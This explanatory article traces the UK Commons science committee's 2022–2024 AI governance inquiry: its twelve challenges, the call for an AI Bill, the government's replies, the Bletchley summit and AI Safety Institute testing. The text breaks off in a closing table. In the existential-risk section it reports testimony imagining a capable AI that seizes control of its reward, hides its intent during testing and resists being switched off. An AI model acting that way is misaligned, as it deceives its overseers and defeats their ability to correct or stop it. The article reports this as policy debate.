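# The UK Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's twelve challenges of AI governance

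## The inquiry and its call for an AI Bill, October 2022 to August 2023

The twelve challenges of AI governance are problems that, in the view of a committee of British MPs, any system for governing artificial intelligence (AI) must address. They range from biased data to the possibility that AI threatens human life. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first listed them in *The governance of artificial intelligence*, the interim report of its inquiry, published on 31 August 2023. In it, the MPs also asked the government to introduce an AI Bill in the coming session of Parliament. Their final report, published in May 2024, proposed an answer to each challenge.

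### The committee and its evidence

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department, takes evidence and publishes recommendations. This one shadowed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was only a few months old. The MPs had started the inquiry as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, and that name appears on *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of their February hearing with Google, Microsoft and BT. The committee was also responsible for checking that decisions across government rest on sound scientific advice, so its AI inquiry could cover police cameras, school coursework and the music business.

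The committee gets its powers from the standing orders of the House of Commons, mainly Standing Order No. 152. It can send for people, papers and records, but it cannot make law. The government must respond to its recommendations, by convention within two months, but need not follow them. Because ministers control most of the Commons' timetable, the committee must in practice persuade the government to introduce any Bill it wants.

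Greg Clark, a Conservative and former business secretary, chaired the committee. Six of its eleven members were Conservatives, four were Labour and one was from the Scottish National Party, so the governing party had a majority on the committee that criticised the government's policy. Eight members met on 19 July 2023 to approve the report. The minutes record no vote against any of its 124 paragraphs.

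The committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It planned to examine the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and the government's own proposals. ChatGPT then brought a fairly specialised subject to public attention. The MPs acknowledged this by having the chatbot write the first paragraph of their introduction, which they disclosed in the second.

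By the summer of 2023 the committee had received over 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses over six days. It heard first from two Oxford researchers in machine learning, then from a trade body, technology companies, suppliers of software for doctors, a science teacher from Southall, the actors' union Equity, the Metropolitan Police and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The witnesses were a good spread of people who build AI or live with its consequences, but the people who would have to govern it were less well represented. None of the 24 was a minister or came from a regulator, although the data protection and medicines regulators sent written evidence. The committee took the prime minister's opinion from what he had told a different committee.

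### The AI White Paper

The UK government published its plan, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (the AI White Paper), on 29 March 2023, halfway through the hearings. A white paper sets out what a government intends to do, often ahead of legislation. The AI White Paper's starting point was that regulators should look at how AI is used rather than at the technology itself. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, so a single set of rules for chatbots would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other.

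The government therefore proposed no new law and no new regulator. It asked existing regulators, each within its own field, to apply five principles:

- safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and without undue danger
- appropriate transparency and explainability: how much a system has to explain depends on what it is for and how risky that is
- fairness: it should not discriminate unfairly or undercut anyone's legal rights
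- accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage, from design to use
- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision that an AI system has made, and get it put right

The White Paper illustrates this approach with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist job applicants. Its system may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to hire, and no single regulator covers that problem. The equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance, which the firm would follow, on what to tell its clients, how to test for bias and how rejected applicants could complain. Only existing laws, such as the Equality Act 2010, would back the guidance. The government stated that its approach would create no new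 rights or routes to redress for the time being.

The government promised to support the framework with a set of central functions, which it would run itself at first. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, assess risks across the economy and look for new ones. They would also support trials of new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones. Regulators would get the principles and some initial guidance within six months, but the first version of the central functions and a draft register of AI risks would take a year or more.

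Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis even to consider the five principles. In response, the government proposed a due regard duty, which would legally require regulators to take the principles into account. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. The government only "anticipated" introducing the duty, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows", and would not introduce it if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it.

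Ministers went slowly because they feared that rigid requirements would burden businesses and soon be out of date, and because they wanted more evidence first. Sir Patrick Vallance supported their caution. As the government's chief scientific adviser, he had warned in a review that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation.

### A technology like any other?

The committee shared some of this calm. It wrote that AI was not magic and that people should not see it as creating sentient machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It saw AI as a tool that humans instruct and whose output they use. This view fits the White Paper well, because if AI is a tool that hospitals and banks use, their existing regulators are the obvious bodies to oversee it. Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, partly supported the committee's view, describing current systems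 as "very far from human-level intelligence", but he also told the committee that the technology had repeatedly gone far beyond what experts expected.

The premise about self-improvement has not lasted. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The size of the effect is uncertain (from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed), and the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic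 in October 2026* (2026). AI is still helping human researchers rather than rebuilding itself alone, but this is much closer to self-improvement than the MPs thought sensible to consider in 2023.

### The case for a Bill

The committee supported the government's main choice in the White Paper, which was to begin with existing regulators. It thought this sensible because new regulators take time to set up. Many existing regulators were already working on AI, some through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance coordinate their work. But the committee suspected that the twelve challenges would need stronger central coordination than the government had planned.

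Its complaint was about speed. The White Paper was five months old and, in the committee's judgement, already at risk of falling behind the technology. Vallance himself had told the MPs, in a separate session, that large generative models had surprised even people very close to the field. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, described regulators that were still working out what technical skills they needed. The committee also had a precedent in mind. Social media had spread for some 20 years before governments made a serious attempt to deal with its harms, and the Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament as the MPs wrote. They preferred the example of human embryology, where the Warnock Report of 1984 led to a system of regulation that they thought successful. (Parliament took until 1990 to pass that law, which is a longer wait than the one the committee was warning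 about.)

The committee first asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of whether existing regulators have the powers, staff and money to deal with AI. The government had conceded in the White Paper that some regulators had little capacity or expertise, and had promised to assess how able they were to apply the principles. The committee asked the government to review legal powers as well, which was useful because even a well-staffed regulator cannot act on a problem outside its remit. In the White Paper's example, British road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so it is of little use when software does the driving.

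Then came the Bill. In the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament, the government lists the laws it plans to propose, and the next one was due in November 2023. The committee's reasoning went like this:

1. The government had already said in the White Paper that it expected to legislate for a due regard duty, so it accepted that some law would probably be necessary.
2. The session starting in November would be the last before a general election.
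3. If the government let that session go by, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the White Paper.
4. Over those three years other countries would be writing their own rules, and these might become the standard that everyone followed, even if they were worse.

The committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session of Parliament. PoliticsHome reported its chair, Greg Clark, as saying that the government had set out the need to legislate and should now "get on with it".

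The committee worried most about rival rules from the European Union. The draft EU AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, banned some uses outright and placed heavier obligations on systems it classed as high-risk. The EU expected to agree the text later in 2023, though it might not apply in full until 2026. Britain wanted to lead the world on AI governance, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had invited governments to a summit on AI safety that autumn. The committee called the summit a golden opportunity in its press notice, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*. It thought a Bill would help rather than hinder Britain's ambition to lead.

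The committee's argument about timing is stronger than its argument about Europe, at least for the Bill it described. The only definite part of that Bill was the due regard duty, which would bind regulators but not AI developers. It is hard to see how that duty would stop EU law from becoming the standard, since British companies selling in Europe must obey EU law whatever Parliament passes. A Bill with more in it might have offered a real alternative, but the committee did not say what else it should contain, and admitted that the best response to some of the challenges was not yet obvious. Its formal request to ministers was also softer than the headline call for a Bill. It asked them to confirm whether legislation was coming and to say what work they had done on its possible contents.

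### Sunak, the companies and the idea of a pause

Sunak had given the opposite view on 4 July 2023, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of all the select committees (Hayward, 2023, *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*). Asked whether Britain's approach would need new legislation, he thought the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". It first had to work out which safeguards it wanted, and for that it needed to test the companies' models. Sunak had already announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would provide access to theirs. He was not ruling out a law for good. In a later written answer, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it was still considering safeguards, which could include the reporting and licensing of large training runs (the computing jobs that produce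 new AI models). Licensing would have gone much further than a due regard duty. The disagreement was therefore partly about timing, because Sunak wanted to know what to put in a law before promising one, while the committee feared that waiting until then would mean losing the chance to pass it.

The companies mostly preferred principles. Jen Gennai of Google favoured an approach that supported innovation "while ensuring guardrails", and Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK thought that principles that stayed valid as the technology changed would put the country in a strong position. Milward called the EU's plan "a model of how not to do it". Katherine Holden of techUK, the trade body, objected that the EU was relying on a fixed list of high-risk uses, which would soon be out of date as new uses appeared. None of these points counts against a short Bill that put the White Paper's principles into law,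 and some businesses had told the government that voluntary principles would not be enough. Outside industry, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute also saw advantages in regulating by context, but thought that everything would depend on how regulators carried it out.

Others wanted much more than a Bill, and had called for developers to pause work on certain kinds of AI so that the rules could catch up. The committee was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable", but did not explain why. It wrote more about the companies that were asking for regulation. It said that politicians could not responsibly ignore AI leaders who called new rules essential, but should remember that firms with an advantageous position sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023.

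The warning is fair for licences and costly safety tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less well to the committee's witnesses from Google and Microsoft, who had praised a system with hardly any new obligations. A dominant firm can also benefit from a system like that. Despite their suspicion, the MPs closed by urging the government "to accelerate, not to pause" its rule-making.

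## The twelve challenges as stated in August 2023

The committee wanted the government to say how it would deal with each of the twelve challenges. The committee defined each challenge in a sentence or so, then took a page or two to set out what witnesses had said, usually without choosing between their views.

### 1. Bias

AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable. The cause is often data, because a system that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices in them. At the January 2023 hearing transcribed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), Michael Osborne gave the example of Amazon, which had admitted in 2018 that its hiring algorithm preferred men to women with otherwise identical CVs. He thought no data could be neutral, since somebody has to decide what is worth measuring.

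Osborne thought better data would not be enough, because an AI system pursues the goal its makers specify, which may not be the one they intended. As an example, he told the MPs about a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. His Oxford colleague Michael Cohen said another cause is that a model may be too simple for the world it describes. If its data includes few women chief executives, it may infer that women do not do that job, because it cannot represent the real reasons there are so few.

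The committee's examples included insurance pricing, recruitment software that links women's names to traditionally female jobs, and facial recognition that works less well for some ethnic groups.

### 2. Privacy, and the example of police facial recognition

AI can identify people and use information about them in ways that go beyond what the public wants. The committee explained this challenge almost entirely through police facial recognition, the main subject of its hearing on 24 May 2023. The transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), describes how the Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses the live version:

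1. Officers draw up a watchlist for one operation, usually 8,000 or 9,000 images of people wanted for particular crimes or by the courts.
2. Cameras on a police van film people walking past, and software from the company NEC turns each face into a set of measurements.
3. The software compares these with the measurements of the faces on the watchlist and scores how similar they are.
4. If a score passes a set threshold, an officer gets an alert showing both pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

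The system deletes every face that does not match at once, and the officers in the van see the passers-by only as pixelated images.

Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, gave the MPs the figures for 2023 so far: six deployments, four true alerts, no false ones and two arrests. She counted each van as a deployment, and the six vans were used in three operations, in Camden, in Islington and at the coronation of King Charles III. The cameras had scanned roughly 84,600 people, according to police records cited by Computer Weekly (2023). Chiswick's figures cover only a few months. The campaigning organisation Big Brother Watch counts every match since the Met first used the technology, and reports that about 85% have been false.

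The number of errors depends heavily on the threshold. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. Glare on a pair of glasses can lower the score of a true match, and strangers who look alike can score high. So a lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also flags more people by mistake.

Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this for the Met and South Wales Police. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, had 405 volunteers walk past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and ran the video against 178,000 custody photographs. No real watchlist is nearly that long, but a short one would have produced too few errors to study. With the face-detection settings held constant, the results were:

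| Threshold | Recognised when on the list | Falsely matched when not on it | Black people falsely matched | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks past the cameras. The software tended to give Black volunteers higher scores against strangers' photographs than it gave white volunteers, so lowering the threshold affected them first. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.6 or above, and recommended keeping the threshold in that range. But at 0.6 the software falsely matched only six people, none of them white, which is too few to reveal anything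 but a very large bias.

False matches also become rarer as the watchlist gets shorter. For a list of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, Mansfield expected about one false alert for every 6,000 people. At that rate the 84,600 people scanned in 2023 would have set off about 14 false alerts, against four true ones. A system can thus be right about nearly everyone who walks past and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list. The Met reported no false alerts at all, which suggests that it was using a stricter threshold than 0.6. (By the end of the year Chiswick was reporting two, according to Biometric Update's *UK police use of facial recognition probed by lawmakers*.)

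In their summary of the test, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the police stressed that the groups did not differ significantly at some of the software's settings. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the test confirmed "significant race and sex biases", which the police could mitigate only by choosing the right settings. It also had documents showing that the Met had often used thresholds below 0.6, and as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Mansfield told the MPs he believed the Met had not been using the settings at which bias appeared.

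Both may be right, since the Met could have changed its practice, but it could change it back. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out to the committee that no clear legal rule required the police to test their systems for accuracy. He also warned that Mansfield's results covered one version of one system and did not apply to others. His warning was fair, because the laboratory later found bias in another company's algorithm, which is used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory published those results in December 2025, as the association of police and crime commissioners announced (APCC, 2025), and the police acknowledged the bias in the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*.

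### 3. Misrepresentation

People can use AI to make material that deliberately misrepresents what someone has done, said or thought. Paul Fleming, general secretary of Equity, described how someone could join still images of a politician into a video of a speech the politician never gave. Banks faced a more immediate problem because many let customers prove their identity by voice over the telephone, and software could already copy a voice well enough to put that check at risk.

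The committee also thought faked material was a significant threat to elections, but its evidence for this was weak. It cited Steve Rolf of the University of Sussex, whose example was social media algorithms that discourage wavering voters from turning out, which could tip a close election without any faked material.

### 4 and 5. Access to data and to compute

The most powerful AI needs very large datasets and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and few organisations have either. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributed certain developers' lead to the data they already held, and proposed a law requiring large technology companies to give researchers access to that data. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes the free sharing of work, wanted more high-quality open datasets instead.

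A smaller firm can sometimes generate its own data, but this is expensive. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug discovery company Exscientia, told the committee that 40% of its staff were laboratory biologists who generated data for its algorithms. This approach works for a specialised tool but is hardly feasible for a model that has to learn from a large part of the internet.

On compute, Sir Nigel Shadbolt feared that private developers would leave university researchers behind. The government had promised a new supercomputer and a separate computing facility for AI research. The committee also mentioned the access to companies' models that Sunak had announced, which is useful for safety testing but does not help a university train its own model.

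### 6. The black box

Some AI systems cannot explain why they produce a particular result, which makes transparency rules hard to satisfy. The law firm Burges Salmon added that the better a system performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. If so, a strict rule on explanation would exclude some of the most accurate systems.

Shadbolt called the idea that future systems had to be opaque "a counsel of despair" and thought that society should demand systems that reveal more of how they reach their results. A group of researchers and clinicians in Birmingham disagreed, at least for medicine. Doctors already use treatments they only partly understand, and the group thought explanation was desirable but not essential for a tool proven safe and effective. Adrian Joseph of BT made a similar point when he called the human brain "the ultimate black box".

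The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A good trial can show that a scanner finds more tumours than radiologists do, even if nobody knows how. But someone who has been refused a loan cannot learn from a trial whether their own refusal was a mistake. Mansfield's study shows how far testing from outside can go. He measured the police system's errors and found the bias without knowing how the system worked or what data NEC had trained it on, but he could not trace the bias to its cause.

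### 7. Open source

Developers can publish the code of their AI models for anyone to inspect, use and change, or they can keep it private. Creative Commons argued for openness because it lowers the cost of entry and spreads the ability to develop AI beyond "a narrow few". Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on AI and medicine at Cambridge, thought health authorities should encourage open platforms because outsiders can inspect them and test their safety.

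OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training methods when it released the model in March 2023, citing both competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that such models would at some point make it easy to do a great deal of harm. The committee found it paradoxical that a company called OpenAI would withhold this information. OpenAI's commercial motive is a reason for suspicion, but it does not refute the safety argument, which gets stronger as models improve. Keeping a model closed also lets a company withdraw it if people misuse it, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded it.

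Openness is also a matter of degree. The committee wrote mainly about code, but OpenAI could have published its training methods without releasing the model, or let outside experts examine the model in private.

### 8. Intellectual property and copyright

Developers train many AI models on text, pictures and music that other people own, often copied from the internet without permission. The committee wanted policy to establish the owners' rights and ensure that they were enforced.

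Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, thought it a simple principle that anyone who uses another person's work needs permission. He had seen no evidence of AI companies asking his industry for licences to train on its music, though it would have welcomed such requests. Since 2014, British law had let researchers copy works for computer analysis, provided that their purpose was not commercial. The government had planned to extend this exception to any purpose, including commercial AI, but dropped the plan in February 2023 after protests from the creative industries. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance thought that this decision would deprive the UK of some of the benefits of AI in research and the economy.

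Under the wider exception, developers could have trained models on artists' work without paying them. Without it, a developer in Britain had to negotiate with many copyright owners or train its models abroad. The Intellectual Property Office was trying to get both sides to agree a voluntary code, and the government had said it might legislate if they failed.

### 9. Liability

If someone uses an AI system to do harm, the law has to establish whether its developer or provider is also liable. This is difficult because several companies may have contributed to the system. For example, one company may train a general model, another may adapt it for recruitment, and an employer may use it to reject applicants. The Trades Union Congress told the committee that such chains make it hard to work out who is responsible for discrimination.

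Few disagreed that responsibility should be shared. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted obligations on developers, providers and users alike. Google's DeepMind wanted to divide them by which part of a system was most likely to lead to harm and what each company could practically do about it. That approach would let the developer of a general model argue that it could not foresee what its customers would do. The committee did not offer a rule of its own.

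### 10. Employment

AI will disrupt the jobs people do and the jobs available to them, and the committee wanted policymakers to anticipate this. Vallance thought the effect could be as big as the industrial revolution's. He wanted the government to work out which jobs were most at risk and how to retrain the people in them.

Others were calmer. Hugh Milward of Microsoft called AI a "co-pilot, not an autopilot". Fleming told the committee that AI offered actors new kinds of work and was nothing to be frightened of. But he also warned at the same hearing that it was already taking jobs from voice artists, as Tech Monitor reported.

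Predictions had a mixed record. Osborne recalled that in 2013 he and his colleagues had put the chance that machines could do the work of fashion models at 98%, and that people had laughed. Ten years later, firms were selling computer-generated models to fashion brands. But the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had forecast in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years, and they were not. Cohen expected the change to come suddenly. He compared workers to horses, which kept their jobs until the combustion engine could do the one thing people needed them for. If he was right, the calm of 2023 was weak evidence of what would follow.

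### 11. International coordination

AI is a global technology, and the committee thought that countries had to develop the rules for it together. Their approaches were already diverging, with a White Paper in the UK, a draft AI Act in the EU and a non-binding set of principles, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in the United States. Osborne favoured common principles because countries faced very similar problems.

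Sunak had told MPs that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was a long way off. The committee wanted as many countries as possible at his summit, and also a separate forum where liberal democracies could protect themselves against states and groups hostile to their values. It did not discuss how the forum might undermine the summit by giving countries that suspect it is aimed at them less reason to share what they know.

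### 12. Existential risk

In its last challenge, the committee said cautiously that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if this is possible, governance must protect national security. The evidence it collected concerns two different dangers. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange wrote mainly about new biological or chemical weapons, accidental military escalation and weaker nuclear deterrence. Cohen was worried about losing control of AI itself, which "national security" describes less well because it could happen without any enemy.

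Cohen compared AI with animals to explain his worry to the committee. A trainer can teach a dog with treats as long as the dog cannot get at them, but a bear would just take them. Developers train AI in a broadly similar way, by rewarding the behaviour they want, and a system much cleverer than people might find it easier to seize control of the reward than to earn it. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people. He thought testing would not help much, because such a system would avoid arousing suspicion while people could still switch it off.

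Systems that only make predictions or imitate humans seemed safe to him, so he wanted rules aimed at systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He was also hopeful that countries could agree, arguing that if a button on Mars promised "geopolitical dominance" but killed everyone when pressed, nobody who understood this would race to reach it. Osborne found the bleak scenario realistic and saw the control of nuclear weapons as a possible template.

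Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, objected that talk of AI with general, human-like abilities leaves no room for rational discussion of anything else. Her objection is about priorities and could be sound even if Cohen was right about the danger. Jen Gennai of Google answered the worry more directly at the February hearing. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she doubted that AI would get out of control, because humans set its objectives and then test and monitor it. But in Cohen's account, the danger comes from how a very capable system pursues an objective that humans have set.

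His story about the button also has a weakness, because it works only if everyone believes that the button kills, and the witnesses did not agree on that. In the White Paper, the government described the risk as "high impact but low probability". The committee did not give its own estimate.

### How the twelve fit together

The twelve challenges are of several kinds, though the committee did not group them. Bias, loss of privacy, misrepresentation, lost jobs and threats to human life are harms. Data and compute are inputs whose scarcity matters mainly because it limits who can compete. The black box is a property of the technology, and open source is a choice developers make about it. Copyright and liability are areas where the law was unclear. International coordination is a way of governing AI rather than a problem AI causes. A government can close a gap in the law with a statute and ease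 a shortage with money, but neither would make a neural network's outputs explainable.

The committee did not rank the challenges either. It asked the government to address all of them, although the risk of human extinction presumably calls for a different amount of effort than bias in insurance pricing.

Ranking the challenges would have helped because some of them conflict. Giving more researchers access to data means letting more people handle personal records. Strong copyright makes training data more expensive, which favours companies that already have plenty. Open models spread the benefits of AI but are also available to people who want to make fake videos or weapons.

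Facial recognition provides a small example of the same problem. Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked Chiswick for the ethnic breakdown of the Met's watchlists, which would have helped the MPs judge whether the system was fair. Chiswick could not provide one because the Met deletes each watchlist within 24 hours to protect people's privacy.

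## The government's reply and the committee's answers, September 2023 to May 2024

The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI Bill. On 8 November Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member of the committee, asked a senior official why the government had left out the law the committee wanted before the election. According to the committee's transcript, Emran Mian, who ran digital policy at the science department, replied that there was not yet evidence that regulators lacked the powers to deal with AI. In December Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, admitted that her department had not done the regulatory gap analysis "as formally" as the committee had in mind. Her top official, Sarah Munby, said that staff were still questioning regulators one by one and that most seemed to need guidance rather than new powers.

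The government's written reply, which the committee published on 16 November, gave another reason. Ministers wanted to learn what AI models could do and how dangerous they were "rather than rushing to legislate". According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, a law firm summary, the government agreed with the twelve challenges and listed what it was already doing about them. It had set up a central team to monitor AI risks, as a minister had told Parliament in September (Parallel Parliament, 2023), and it wanted schools to teach more digital skills. Bristows' *AI Governance Update*, from another law firm, judged that much of the reply repeated earlier announcements.

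The government also linked bias, liability and copyright to large general-purpose models. This suited its plan to test such models but fitted the committee's evidence less well, because some of that evidence concerned specialised software, such as police facial recognition.

Greg Clark pressed Donelan on 13 December about the due regard duty, which the government had expected to introduce. He asked how a "one-clause Bill" could stifle innovation. She did not explain how, but said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that alone, and that passing a law takes about a year while the next models were six months away. Her point about timing is reasonable for a law on AI developers, but the duty would have applied to regulators, whatever the next models could do. Clark's colleague Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, agreed with her and was pleased that there was no Bill, because the people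 calling for one had not told him what it should contain.

### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak's AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The committee had wanted the twelve challenges to form the summit's agenda, but the government chose a narrower one. Four of the summit's five objectives concerned AI safety, mainly the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. Copyright, liability and jobs did not appear in any of them.

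Some of the challenges came up anyway. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak at the summit, told the MPs about a demonstration of bias in which a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class. He said the hardest questions for delegates to settle had been about open-source models, whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety problems, and where poorer countries fit in when so few companies can afford to train the largest models.

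The summit came closest to what the committee wanted on international coordination, providing something like both the broad gathering and the separate forum for liberal democracies that the MPs had asked for. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to produce a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, Sunak met AI companies and like-minded governments without China, and they agreed that governments would test new models before release.

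### The policy paper of February 2024

The government published its response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024, having promised it by the end of 2023. It kept the five principles but still gave them no legal force. It promised the regulatory gap analysis, £10 million to improve regulators' knowledge of AI, and a steering committee to coordinate the regulators. It asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Clark welcomed the gap analysis in the press notice *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*.

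The government also gave way on a smaller point, making it compulsory for its departments to use a standard form to publish how their algorithms help them make decisions. The form had been voluntary for public bodies, and Clark had complained to Mian that only six reports had appeared in over a year.

Its most important admission concerned general-purpose models. The White Paper's approach was to regulate each use of AI separately, but one model may work in both hospitals and recruitment, and a single flaw could then do harm in both. No regulator covers all of that, and many would struggle to enforce their rules against the company that built the model. The government therefore made a case for binding duties on the few developers of the most capable models. It would identify these models by the compute used to train them and by tests of what they could do. But it would legislate only if:

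- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had found targeted measures that would help
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- a law would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition

All of these are matters of judgement, and the government would be the judge.

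### From an immediate Bill to a conditional one

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called a general election. By then it had heard 33 witnesses. The nine new ones included Donelan and the heads of the communications and data protection regulators, whose testimony filled the main gap in the committee's earlier evidence.

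The committee recommended that the next government "stand ready" to legislate if regulators' work, existing law and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It said the government should set out criteria for that decision, such as a model's performance or the compute used to train it, and then report to Parliament every three months on whether AI had met them.

Nine months earlier the same committee had wanted a Bill in the next session. The election explains part of the change, because that session was over and, as the MPs noted, there was no time left even to update regulators' powers. But the change looks more like a retreat than a response to timing. The committee did not ask the next government to put a Bill in its first King's Speech, though it could have. It also left the due regard duty, the core of the Bill it wanted in 2023, out of its recommendations, and its new condition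 for a law was close to the one ministers had set in February.

The members who approved the report may have been comfortable with that. Only five attended the meeting on 23 May, all of them Conservatives, and Metcalfe took the chair in Clark's absence. (The minutes do not show who had shaped the draft.)

The request for published criteria was an improvement on 2023. The government had proposed compute and capability thresholds to decide which developers a law would cover, and the committee wanted similar measures to help decide when to pass one. Without published criteria, a government can always say that it does not yet understand the risks well enough to legislate. Ministers would still write the criteria and assess themselves against them, but they would have to present that assessment to Parliament four times a year.

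### The £10 million for regulators

The committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 14 regulators, it comes to about £714,000 each. The MPs calculated that one such share was roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's yearly UK turnover, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion.

The comparison shows little about what regulators need, because Microsoft sells many things besides AI and the government had not promised each regulator an equal share. The AI Safety Institute's budget is a better comparison. Mian had told the MPs that the institute had £100 million for two financial years, ten times the new money for all 14 regulators together. Yet the government was relying on those regulators to deal with almost every use of AI in the economy. Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, said that the Treasury had capped her budget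 in cash terms for years and that she would need more money to do more on AI. The committee wanted the next government to agree further funding with the regulators and to consider a levy on industry.

### The AI Safety Institute and unreleased models

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute just before the summit, turning a taskforce set up earlier in 2023 into a permanent body. Its job was to test advanced models, research safety and share information with other governments. It would not regulate companies or certify models as safe. At the summit Sunak complained that only the companies had tested new models until then, and said "That must change", as reported in City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. He wanted the institute to be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies released them in 2024, according to UKTN (2023).

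The testing depended on the companies' goodwill. Clifford told the MPs that the agreement was not binding and that companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The institute had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. It would test each model in the form the public would get.

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. The institute published tests of five models in May, but all were already available to the public.

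The committee thought that a lack of access, "if true", would undermine the institute's purpose. It asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, and to report the findings and whether any developer had refused to make changes. It also said that the government should name any companies that had denied access and publish their reasons.

This demand was sensible, since publicity was about the only penalty available under a voluntary agreement. But it would have been hard to apply fairly, because it was unclear exactly what each company had promised, or even which companies had made promises. Clifford counted nine companies, including Elon Musk's. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* also listed nine, but left out Musk's company and counted Google DeepMind separately from Google.

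Access later improved in at least one prominent case. In 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### The twelve answers

The committee described its answers to the twelve challenges as a "starter for ten" rather than finished policy.

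| Challenge | The committee's position | What it wanted done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias | Firms must reduce bias, not just admit to it | Independent tests before use, and regular bias statistics similar to pay gap reports |
| 2. Privacy | The right balance depends on the context | Detailed guidance from regulators, with penalties or bans for breaches |
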